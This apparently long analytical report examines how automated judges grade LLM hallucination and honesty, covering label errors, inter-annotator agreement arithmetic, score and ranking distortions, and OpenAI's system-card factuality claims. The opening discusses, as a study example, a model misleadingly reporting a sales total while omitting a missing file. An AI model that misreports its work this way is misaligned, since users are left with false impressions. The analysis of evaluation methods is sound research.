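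Suppose a user asks for total sales from three regional files, one of which is missing, and the model replies, "The regional files show sales of $4.2 million." This is true of the two files it found, but the user will probably conclude that the total covers all three. If the model had written "the available regional files", some users would suspect that one was missing and others wouldn't notice. A user who had deleted the third file that morning wouldn't be misled by either wording. A judge that sees only the log and the message can't tell what the user already knew or would infer.

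Ren and colleagues avoid disputed judgments by limiting MASK to false statements. This makes the results easier to defend, but a model could score perfectly while leaving users with a false impression. OpenAI's broken-search test does penalize an omission, and the report on GPT-6 Astra lists it under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users." The same carefully worded message could therefore count as honest in one company's published score and deceptive in another's.

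A clear rule about what a model must disclose would remove some of the uncertainty. If a model has to list every missing file, for example, a judge can look for the list. OpenAI says added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions in the new models.

Such a rule can also produce false positives. When OpenAI sorted the deception it had found in GPT-5 and o3 by type, GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, where the model decided not to cite its sources despite instructions to do so. In many of these cases, there were no relevant sources to cite. A judge that checks whether the model followed the instruction will flag those responses, but one that checks whether they misled the user may not.

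## Can stronger automated judges settle the disputed cases?

Several groups have had people re-examine cases where language models contradict human labels. The models were right often enough to be useful, but many of the cases had no clear answer. People who label data get tired, skim long passages and overlook things, while a model can check thousands of sources cheaply, so when the two conflict, the label may be wrong. If that were usually true, evaluators could let the best available model decide, and disputed judgments would matter less with every new generation of models.

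### The case for trusting the models

Some human errors are clear. In the citation study by Thakur and colleagues, one answer gave 19 as the age of both Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas when they dated. The cited passage gives the same ages, but the human judge chose "no support", while GPT-4o chose "full support". The researchers found that people often missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage.

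Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for such errors in four of the datasets that TRUE had converted to yes-or-no labels. They combined the answers of four language models on 640 examples, and two experts relabeled the examples where the combined answer contradicted the original label. The experts concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In one example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset had labeled this inconsistent. When the models were more than 95% confident in contradicting a label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

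*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) had two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge two sets of summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model quoted the first unsupported phrase it found, if any, and explained its verdict. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases where the models and the label didn't all agree. The table shows how often the adjudicators sided with the models when both contradicted the label.

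| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Models found a hallucination, label said there was none | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Models found none, label said there was one | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Both kinds of conflict | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

The 34 SummEval cases in the first row are the best evidence for the models. A SummEval summary counts as free of hallucinations only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency, so the models found something that none of the three had marked down. The models did this with their reasoning features off or at the lowest setting, and current models would probably find more.

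### What the adjudicators saw

The adjudicators could see the original label and both models' explanations before they decided. An explanation can help a reader find a real error, but it can also lead them to mistake a harmless paraphrase for an error. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, had not done this kind of labeling before, and applied their own definitions of hallucination.

When both models reported a hallucination, the adjudicators agreed in 43 of 44 cases across the two datasets, but when both models found none, the adjudicators agreed in only 27 of 40. The original annotators may have missed errors more often than they reported ones that weren't there, or the adjudicators may have accepted almost any specific complaint. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to review the same summaries without seeing the models' explanations.

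The tie-breaking rule also favored the models. The adjudicators initially agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of the SummEval ones, so they split on 5 and 17 cases, respectively. If discussion didn't settle a case, a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the final label. When the adjudicators are split and both models disagree with the original label, the models' label always wins 3–2. Atasoy and colleagues don't report how many cases went to a vote.

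They also reviewed only the first 100 of SummEval's 242 conflicts and assumed the other 142 would turn out the same way. Nobody re-examined the summaries on which both models agreed with the label, so any labeling errors that both models repeated remain in the data.

The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues were also authors, but they saw neither the original labels nor the models' answers. The published percentages imply that they sided with the models in about 84 of 182 conflicts, or 46%, ranging from 28% to 62% across the four datasets. Hiding the labels may explain part of the difference from 71% and 87%, and the older models and different datasets could explain the rest. The experts disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the examples before discussing them.

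Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 citation pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed, so the new person could agree with at most one of them on each pair. On topics where the first judge had worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the new person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and with the first judge on 31%. On the remaining 18%, the new person chose the label neither had chosen.

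This favors GPT-4o, but the judges seem to have applied different standards for how much of a sentence a passage must cover, rather than making careless mistakes. The first human judges had chosen "no support" for 47% of the 537 pairs. GPT-4o and a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, each chose "partial support" for about half, and the new person chose "full support" for half.

### Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other

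An automated judge is often considered good enough to replace a human annotator if it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) uses this argument to justify GPT-5-nano as its judge. Two graduate students and the model labeled 200 claims from FActScore, a set of questions that ask for biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. A reader could defend OpenAI's 75% figure for its factuality grader in the same way.

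This test is easier to pass than it looks. When there are only two labels and the students disagree, the judge has to match one of them. Let d be the share of claims on which two people disagree, and w the share on which the judge contradicts both. The judge's average agreement with the two people is

(1 − d − w) + d/2 = 1 − d/2 − w

The people agree with each other on 1 − d of the claims, so the judge does at least as well whenever w ≤ d/2. The more the people disagree, the more often the judge can contradict them where they do agree. Here d is 27%, so GPT-5-nano could have contradicted both students on 13.5% of the claims and still passed. The published rates imply that it did so on about 10%, or roughly one in eight of the claims on which the students agreed. (The rates don't exactly fit 200 complete sets of labels, so these figures are approximate.)

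The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors go mostly in one direction. Suppose two people check 200 claims. Both accept 108, both reject 36, and they disagree on the other 56, with each person rejecting 28 of them. They agree on 72% of the claims, and each reports an error rate of 32%. The table shows three possible judges, each of which contradicts both people on 20 claims.

| Judge | The 56 disputed claims | The 20 claims where it contradicts both people | Agreement with each person | Error rate it reports |
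|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Rejects half | 10 false flags, 10 misses | 76% | 32% |
| Strict | Rejects all | 20 false flags | 76% | 56% |
| Lenient | Accepts all | 20 misses | 76% | 8% |

All three judges agree with each person more than the people agree with each other, but the strict judge reports seven times as many errors as the lenient one. Chen and colleagues don't report the direction of GPT-5-nano's errors. They instructed it to label ambiguous claims false, which would make it stricter than the students unless the students followed the same rule.

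*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in entailment data. On MNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the human majority about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (alpha of 0.72 and 0.70). But when all five annotators chose the same label, the model chose a different one on 11% of MNLI pairs and 20% of pairs in SNLI, the caption dataset. Some of the SNLI disagreements may come from that dataset's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, which a model wouldn't necessarily assume. On MNLI, the model offset its disagreements on unanimous pairs with higher agreement on the most disputed ones, where its alpha with the majority was 0.37 and the annotators' alpha with each other was 0.04.

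A judge can appear to outperform human raters on disputed items without being better than they are, because selecting items on which certain people disagree makes those people look unreliable compared with anyone else. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of software documentation and code, which involve more taste than entailment does. On the code summaries that divided raters most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the combined human rating was 0.43 higher in alpha than the raters' agreement with one another. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to select the disputed summaries. The human "judge" had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python.

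Across all items, the judges agreed with the human ratings less closely than a human rater did. Newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better.

### Which people a judge agrees with

A judge can also agree well with one group of people and hardly at all with another. In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared both groups' ratings with those of six versions of the model Qwen2.5, the largest of which had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, but with the crowdworkers it never exceeded 0.06.

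Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings barely distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, so they may have been rating something other than summary quality. Most evaluators would probably side with the experts, which is reasonable but is still a choice about whose standard to use. They would have to make that choice even if they used a larger model as the judge.

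Evaluators can show a judge which standard they want by giving it labeled examples. Tamber and colleagues did this with FaithJudge, which reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on the clearer FaithBench summaries. Even a small seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model reached 71.9% with examples, higher than the best judge without them. Examples mattered more than capability on this test, though they may have revealed some answers.

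The examples helped much less on the disputed summaries. When FaithJudge could also answer "benign", it used that label for only 10 of the 84 summaries that annotators had called benign. It labeled 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted hallucinations. The annotators themselves had often disagreed about this category, so the examples may not have contained a consistent standard to learn.

### Errors that better models can fix, and choices they can't

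The clearest estimate of how many conflicts a better judge could resolve comes from Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and looked for cases where a model contradicted the label. They kept only those in which three automated checks approved the model's reasoning, which left 344. Two of the researchers then reviewed each one:

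| Finding | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |

Of the 185 cases with a clear answer, the models got 117 (63%) right. The automated checks probably raised that figure by removing badly argued verdicts. The size of the ambiguous group also depends on the reviewers, who saw the models' reasoning and initially agreed with each other on only 52% of the cases.

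Better models should reduce both kinds of clear error. They are less likely to miss a fact at the end of a passage, or to confuse police with security specialists, as GPT-4o did in one of the citation judgments. They can also find more human labeling mistakes.

In one of the ambiguous cases, however, the judge has to decide whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same football team. A stronger model is more likely to know Manchester United's nickname and therefore accept the claim. But someone who doesn't follow football may not accept it, and the model's knowledge doesn't settle whether the claim counts as supported for that reader.

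Strong models also disagree with each other about such cases. Seo and colleagues found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. Part of that difference comes from the selection method, which put every example that all four original models labeled correctly into the clear set. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also applied Valjakka and colleagues' faithfulness prompt very differently.

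Future models might agree with each other more often, perhaps because they learn from similar data. That would make scores easier to reproduce, but the models could all be applying the wrong standard for a particular test. Even if every judge accepted that Nicklaus won the Masters six times, a developer who wanted summaries to use only information from the article would still have to decide whether that claim broke the rule.

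## How far can disputed judgments move a score, a ranking or a safety claim?

Even if a developer hasn't decided whether a summary may say that Nicklaus won the Masters, the score it publishes will include the judge's verdicts on such claims. Mistaken and disputed verdicts can more than triple a low fault rate and reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores. They are much less likely to explain a large gap, because the judge would have to treat the two systems very differently to create one.

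### From true faults to reported ones

Suppose for now that every claim has a correct label. Let p be the share of a system's claims that are faults, d the share of those faults that the judge flags, and f the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. Then

observed rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

If 2% of the claims are faults, and the judge flags 90% of faults and 5% of sound claims, the observed rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong, even though the judge is fairly good, because sound claims outnumber faults 49 to 1.

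False flags matter more as models improve. If the developer eliminated every fault, this judge would still flag 5% of claims. A low score limits how many claims were wrongly flagged, since a judge that flags 1% of all claims can't have wrongly flagged more than 1%, but it doesn't limit how many faults the judge missed.

Disputed claims make p uncertain, because an annotator who rejects the Masters claim will count more faults in the same summaries than one who accepts it. A judge that accepts the claim has missed a fault according to the first annotator's labels but made no error according to the second's. The values of d and f therefore depend on which human labels the judge is compared with.

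### When two systems face the same judge

A second system, with faults in 4% of its claims, would score 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.4%, from the same judge. For any two systems A and B on which the judge has the same d and f,

observed gap = (p_B − p_A) × (d − f)

In this case the gap shrinks from 2 points to 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 points. The system with fewer faults still ranks higher, as it always will if the judge is more likely to flag a fault than a sound claim. The relative difference shrinks much more. System A has half as many faults as system B, but its score is only 20% lower.

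The ranking may no longer hold if the judge makes more errors on one system than on the other. If it wrongly flags 8% of A's sound claims and 5% of B's, A scores 9.6% and B still scores 8.4%, so A looks worse even though it has half as many faults. A 1.7-point difference between the false-flag rates would be enough to produce a tie.

Automated judges make different errors on different systems, partly because of how the systems write. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five automated judges with human labels on claims from summaries, answers and other texts. The judges often rejected supported claims that shared few two-word sequences with the source, and often accepted unsupported claims that shared many. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. Judges will therefore wrongly flag more claims from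 a system that paraphrases than from one that copies, and will miss more of the unsupported claims from the system that copies.

Long sources cause a similar problem. Some judges split a document into chunks and accept a claim only if at least one chunk supports it on its own, so they can wrongly reject a claim that combines facts from the beginning and the end. When Godbole and Jia made one judge use 500-token chunks, its false-flag rate on a set of Wikipedia claims rose from 16% to 36%.

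OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking on typical ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI thought its process for removing personal details from conversations might be causing false positives, and that these might affect the two models differently. In the hint tests, changing the classifier was enough to move one model from first place to seventh.

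### From claims to whole answers

Scoring whole answers magnifies these errors. If each sound claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, about a third of flawless 20-claim answers will be flagged, but only 18% of flawless 10-claim answers. A system that gives the longer answers will therefore seem to hallucinate nearly twice as often as one that gives the shorter answers, even if neither makes any mistakes.

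A judge's errors may not be independent, because one misreading of a document can affect every claim about it. If the judge still wrongly flags 2% of claims, the share of flawless 20-claim answers that get at least one flag could range from 2%, if every claim in the affected answers is flagged, to 40%, if no answer has more than one flag.

Response length affects the comparison between models even when the error flags are correct. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Read literally, the 23% figure implies that at least 18% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, so it may instead mean that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be incorrect. In that case, if errors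 are independent, about a quarter more claims per response would account for the difference.

### Leaving the disputes open

An evaluator can work out how much disputed claims could change a score without settling them. If annotators agree that a share a of a system's claims are faults and dispute a further share u, the fault rate lies between a and a + u. Suppose system A has 4% agreed faults and 3% disputed claims, while system B has 6% and 0.5%. A's fault rate is then between 4% and 7% and B's is between 6% and 6.5%, so either system could have the lower rate.

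| Share of disputed claims counted as faults | System A | System B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 6.0% | A |
| Half | 5.5% | 6.25% | A |
| 80% | 6.4% | 6.4% | Tie |
| All | 7.0% | 6.5% | B |

Both rankings are defensible. If the evaluator counts the same share of disputed claims against both systems, the order can reverse only when the system with fewer agreed faults has more disputed claims, by a margin that exceeds its lead. System A leads by 2 points on agreed faults and has 2.5 points more in disputed claims.

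If the judge might be strict with one system and lenient with the other, their order is certain only when their ranges don't overlap. B's range, from 6% to 6.5%, lies inside A's, so their order is uncertain. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo whichever labels counted as hallucinations, but their ranges (49% to 84% and 44% to 62%) overlap. Their order would therefore stay the same with a judge that treats both models alike, but could change if the judge were stricter with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

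More data won't narrow these ranges. With 1,000 independent claims, a fault rate of 5% has a 95% sampling margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 claims the margin falls to 0.4. But about 3% of System A's claims will still be disputed, and a confidence interval based on sample size alone doesn't account for that.

### Similar accuracy, different scores

Godbole and Jia show how much of this happens with real judges. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three smaller models trained for the task, of which Bespoke-7B was the strongest. The claims came from 11 datasets, which became 14 when they split one into four.

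GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had nearly the same balanced accuracy, about 77% on average, but flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could therefore see a largely different set of mistakes after switching judges.

Two judges can also have nearly the same balanced accuracy but differ in which error they make more often. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo missed 47% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 32% of supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60.8%. Bespoke-7B missed 33% and wrongly flagged 47%, for a balanced accuracy of 60.0%.

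The table shows the effect on scores for summaries of broadcast interviews. The last two columns cover one of the six systems that wrote the summaries. By the human labels, 19.2% of this system's claims were unsupported, and 49.0% of its summaries contained at least one unsupported claim.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Faults missed | Sound claims flagged | Claims flagged, one system | Summaries flagged, same system |
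|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 59.3% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 57.6% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-7B | 72.1% | 47.5% | 8.4% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 68.4% | 44.9% | 18.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 37.3% | 25.1% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

The highest claim-level rate is five times the lowest, although the judges' balanced accuracies are within six points of one another. The formula for the observed rate predicts most of this gap. The average true rate across the six systems was about 19.5%, so the formula gives 0.195 × 0.407 + 0.805 × 0.037, or about 11%, for GPT-4-turbo and about 32% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. Both figures match the judges' actual averages.

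Judges don't always err in the same direction, either. GPT-4-turbo undercounted faults for all six systems on the interview summaries, but Godbole and Jia found that judges generally overcounted them on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied texts. An evaluator who measures a judge's errors on one dataset can't assume they will be similar on another.

### How often the judges misorder systems

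Godbole and Jia also tested whether the judges could tell which systems were better. Eight of the datasets had output from six systems, which gives 15 pairs per dataset. For each pair, they used a two-proportion z-test, which compares the difference between two error rates with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of claims, and r is the error rate for all the claims combined. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Godbole and Jia ran the test with the human labels and again with the judge's labels. They counted a pair of systems as incorrectly ordered if one set of labels gave a significant difference and the other didn't.

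By this test, GPT-4-turbo ordered 26% of pairs incorrectly and Bespoke-7B 20%. On the interview summaries, the human labels showed no significant differences, but GPT-4-turbo's labels showed five. On a set of meeting summaries, the human labels showed five and Bespoke-7B's showed none. When a judge's labels and the human labels both showed a significant difference for the same pair, the difference was always in the same direction.

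The phrase "incorrectly ordered" makes these percentages sound worse than they are. Typically, a judge found a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, or missed one that they did. A second panel of annotators would also produce some mismatches, because a pair can fall just above the significance threshold with one set of labels and just below it with another. Godbole and Jia had no second panel, so they couldn't measure how often that happens.

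The comparison between the two judges reverses when it is based on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On six datasets where the systems' true error rates weren't very close, tau averaged 0.84 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-7B. With six systems, that means about 1.2 and 2.5 reversed pairs out of 15. Godbole and Jia consider such correlations unreliable with so few systems, so neither measure is a strong reason to prefer one judge over the other.

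### Adjusting the judge

Godbole and Jia tried three ways to bring a judge's rates closer to the human rates. The judge was Bespoke-7B, which scores each claim and normally flags those below 0.5. They used it on the four parts of RAGTruth, adjusted it with human labels for one system, and tested the result on the other five.

- **Matching the rate** moves this cut-off to bring the judge's fault rate for the labeled system as close as possible to the annotators' rate.
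- **Maximizing accuracy** moves the cut-off to the point with the highest balanced accuracy.
- **Correcting the count** keeps the cut-off and estimates the true rate from the observed one, using the judge's d and f on the labeled system.

The table gives the average distance between the judge's rate and the human rate, in percentage points.

| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Matching the rate | Maximizing accuracy | Correcting the count |
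|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Descriptions of Yelp businesses | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Matching the rate was the only method that helped on all four parts. Maximizing balanced accuracy made the rates worse everywhere, probably because it gives the few faults as much weight as the many sound claims, and so accepts many false flags to catch a few more faults. Correcting the count can fail badly when the labeled system makes few errors, because d then depends on only a few examples. When the labeled system was GPT-3.5-turbo, which made the fewest errors, the corrected rates for the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were off by 65.6 points on average.

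Matching the rate also has a weakness, because it relies on false flags and misses canceling out. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 2.2% of sound claims. The measured fault rate is then 10% for a system with a true rate of 10%, but 3.8% for one with a true rate of 2% and 25.5% for one with a true rate of 30%. The method can therefore be accurate for typical systems and still understate the difference between the best and worst ones.

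### When someone reviews the labels

These comparisons treat the human labels as correct. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that some labels may be wrong or ambiguous, but their method counts any resulting disagreement between judge and label as the judge's error. Seo and colleagues re-examined examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 that Godbole and Jia used, which gives some idea of how common such labels are. Of the 1,749 examples in their study, 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label.

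The ambiguous share would probably have been higher in unfiltered data. Seo and colleagues had discarded about 42% of their examples because a language model that saw only the statement classified it as ambiguous or impossible to verify. In 38% of the remaining ambiguous cases, the main problem was that the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as by omitting a person's full name. In another 10%, it was numerical precision, such as whether 1000.3 supports 1000. A system that fills in names and rounds numbers will therefore have more disputed claims than one that copies them as written.

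The review also changed the fault rate, the share of claims that are unsupported. Seo and colleagues had balanced their data so that about half of the claims were labeled unsupported. After the review, 693 were clearly unsupported, 897 were clearly supported and 159 were ambiguous. The fault rate is therefore between 39.6% and 48.7%, depending on how many of the ambiguous claims are counted as unsupported. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the number of unsupported labels fell from 47 to 21.

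To see how this affected rankings, Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and scored nine judges before and after these changes. The scores are macro F1, which averages a judge's performance on supported and unsupported claims. A perfect score is 100. MiniCheck 7B in this table is the same model as Bespoke-7B.

| Judge | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
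|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 7 | 79.5 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 8 | 78.1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, behind three judges it had led by less than four points each. The other eight judges kept their order relative to one another, so only 3 of the 36 pairs changed places. Problems with almost 16% of the labels therefore had little effect on this ranking, except on MiniCheck, which is a different kind of judge from the rest.

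Even that change may be partly an artifact. The human reviewers saw an example only if at least one of four language models had contradicted its label, so the review could remove or reverse labels that those models contradicted, but not wrong labels that all four agreed with. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but kept other models from some of the same companies, which may make similar judgments. Removing the 159 ambiguous examples was also bound to help o1 more than MiniCheck, because measured against the original labels of those examples, o1 scored only 9.4, far worse than random guessing, while MiniCheck scored 30.9.

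### The factuality claims for GPT-5

The same arithmetic can test a published safety claim. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated less than earlier models on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI gave these results, with browsing enabled:

| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
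|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The share of claims the grader marked incorrect fell by 8.2 percentage points, or 65%, from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and by 3.3 points, or 26%, from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. If gpt-5-thinking was really no better than o3 and the grader's 4.5% for it was right, the grader must have wrongly flagged 8.2% of o3's claims, which is 65% of the claims it flagged for that model. If the grader was instead right about o3, it must have missed 65% of gpt-5-thinking's errors.

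For gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, the share is 26% in both scenarios. If the grader makes no errors on the other model, the share always equals the relative reduction that the company reports. It is hard to believe that a grader would be wrong about two-thirds of what it flags for one model and make no mistakes on its successor. An imbalance of a quarter is much more plausible.

Godbole and Jia's results give a rough idea of how much a judge's errors can differ between systems. For each of their five judges, the highest and lowest differences between the judge's rate and the human rate were 4 to 6 points apart on the interview summaries and 5 to 12 points apart on the meeting summaries. All ten spreads exceed 3.3 points, and three exceed 8.2.

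This comparison is probably too harsh on OpenAI. The spreads are extremes among six systems, and the judges were older than OpenAI's grader. The published percentages imply only about 105 summaries per system, so some of the variation must be chance. Two successive models from one company may also write more alike than those six systems did. Still, the comparison supports more confidence in the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking than in the one from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main.

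### OpenAI's reason for trusting the grader

People agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". OpenAI gives this as its reason for trusting the grader.

The finding is plausible, because people overlook errors that a model with web access can catch. But OpenAI doesn't report how many disagreements it inspected, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's. It also doesn't report agreement separately for each model. Those figures matter most for comparing models, because a grader that finds more real errors than people do can still produce more false flags for one model than for another.

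The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the published error rates. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so claims that it rejected and people accepted could make up at most 12.9% of a typical sample. The rest of the 25% disagreement, at least 12.1% of the sample, would have to be claims that people rejected and the grader accepted. If people had confirmed half of the grader's flags, they would have rejected about twice as many claims as it did, which doesn't fit well with a grader that finds more errors than people.

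The most likely explanation is that the sample contained a much larger share of flagged claims than ordinary traffic does. That would be a sensible way to test a grader, but the 75% would then not estimate how often people and the grader disagree about ordinary claims.

The per-response figures need a further adjustment because the new models made fewer claims per response. The table implies about 6.5 claims per response for gpt-5-main and 7.8 for GPT-4o. If gpt-5-main had made 7.8 claims per response with the same rate of major errors, and errors were independent, about 13.7% of its responses would have contained a major error, instead of 11.6%. Most of the gap to GPT-4o's 20.6% would remain.

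On the LongFact and FActScore questions, gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. The grader was o3 itself, which would probably miss some of its own errors and make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

### What OpenAI has reported since

Later reports give outsiders less to check. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) again used a grader with web access, but its section on hallucinations doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in five areas, including law and finance. The grader must therefore have wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of claims, but the rate doesn't show how many errors it missed.

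When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it said that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, but warned that the models that detected the errors can make mistakes themselves. In the system card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The two statements may be based on different settings, since the tests in the announcement used maximum reasoning effort and a search tool.

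The 2026 cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra use a different test, which measures factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. Neither card's section on factual errors gives a figure for agreement between the grader and people. For Astra, OpenAI reports two measures for whole responses but no error rate for individual claims. It says that Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere in the card, it warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. The 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking therefore can't serve as a baseline for Astra.

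Scores can also change within a single launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both original figures. They probably measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, since OpenAI also says in the post that Astra makes such claims three times less often than Sol.

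OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. An engineer at another company, Snorkel AI, said randomness in the judge could also be a cause. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether grading contributed to the change. Astra stayed well ahead, and the gap between the models hardly changed, going from 8.0 points to 7.4. But Sol's rate went from 2.9 times Astra's to 4.7 times, so a headline about the relative improvement would have changed a great deal.

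Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that the Astra system card gives barely any details about this benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't work out the sampling margin. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin would be about 2.8 points either way with 200 items and 1.2 points with 1,000.

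## How should an evaluation record and report disputed judgments?

Even a sampling margin for Astra's 4.2% wouldn't show how many of the counted errors careful people would dispute. An evaluator can handle disputed cases in five main ways. The table applies each to the claim that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times.

| Option | What happens to the Masters claim | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
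| Stricter written rule | The rule decides, for example by banning outside knowledge | One score that others can reproduce | The rule may be wrong for other uses |
| Third label | Annotators mark it "needs outside knowledge" | The number of such claims | People may disagree about when to use the label |
| Removal | The evaluator leaves it out | A clean set for comparing judges | The score no longer covers everything the model wrote |
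| Label distribution | The data show that, say, three of five people accepted it | The size of the split | Several annotators per claim |
| Range | The evaluator scores it once as sound and once as a fault | The effect on the final score | No single number to rank models by |

### Rules, extra labels and removal

A stricter rule is the easiest option, and it works well when people disagree about the task rather than the text. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined, from ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what a speaker meant. "Supported" is vague until someone specifies whether outside knowledge counts. One line in the guidelines can settle that for the Masters claim, but it won't clarify an ambiguous sentence like the one about the chemical plant.

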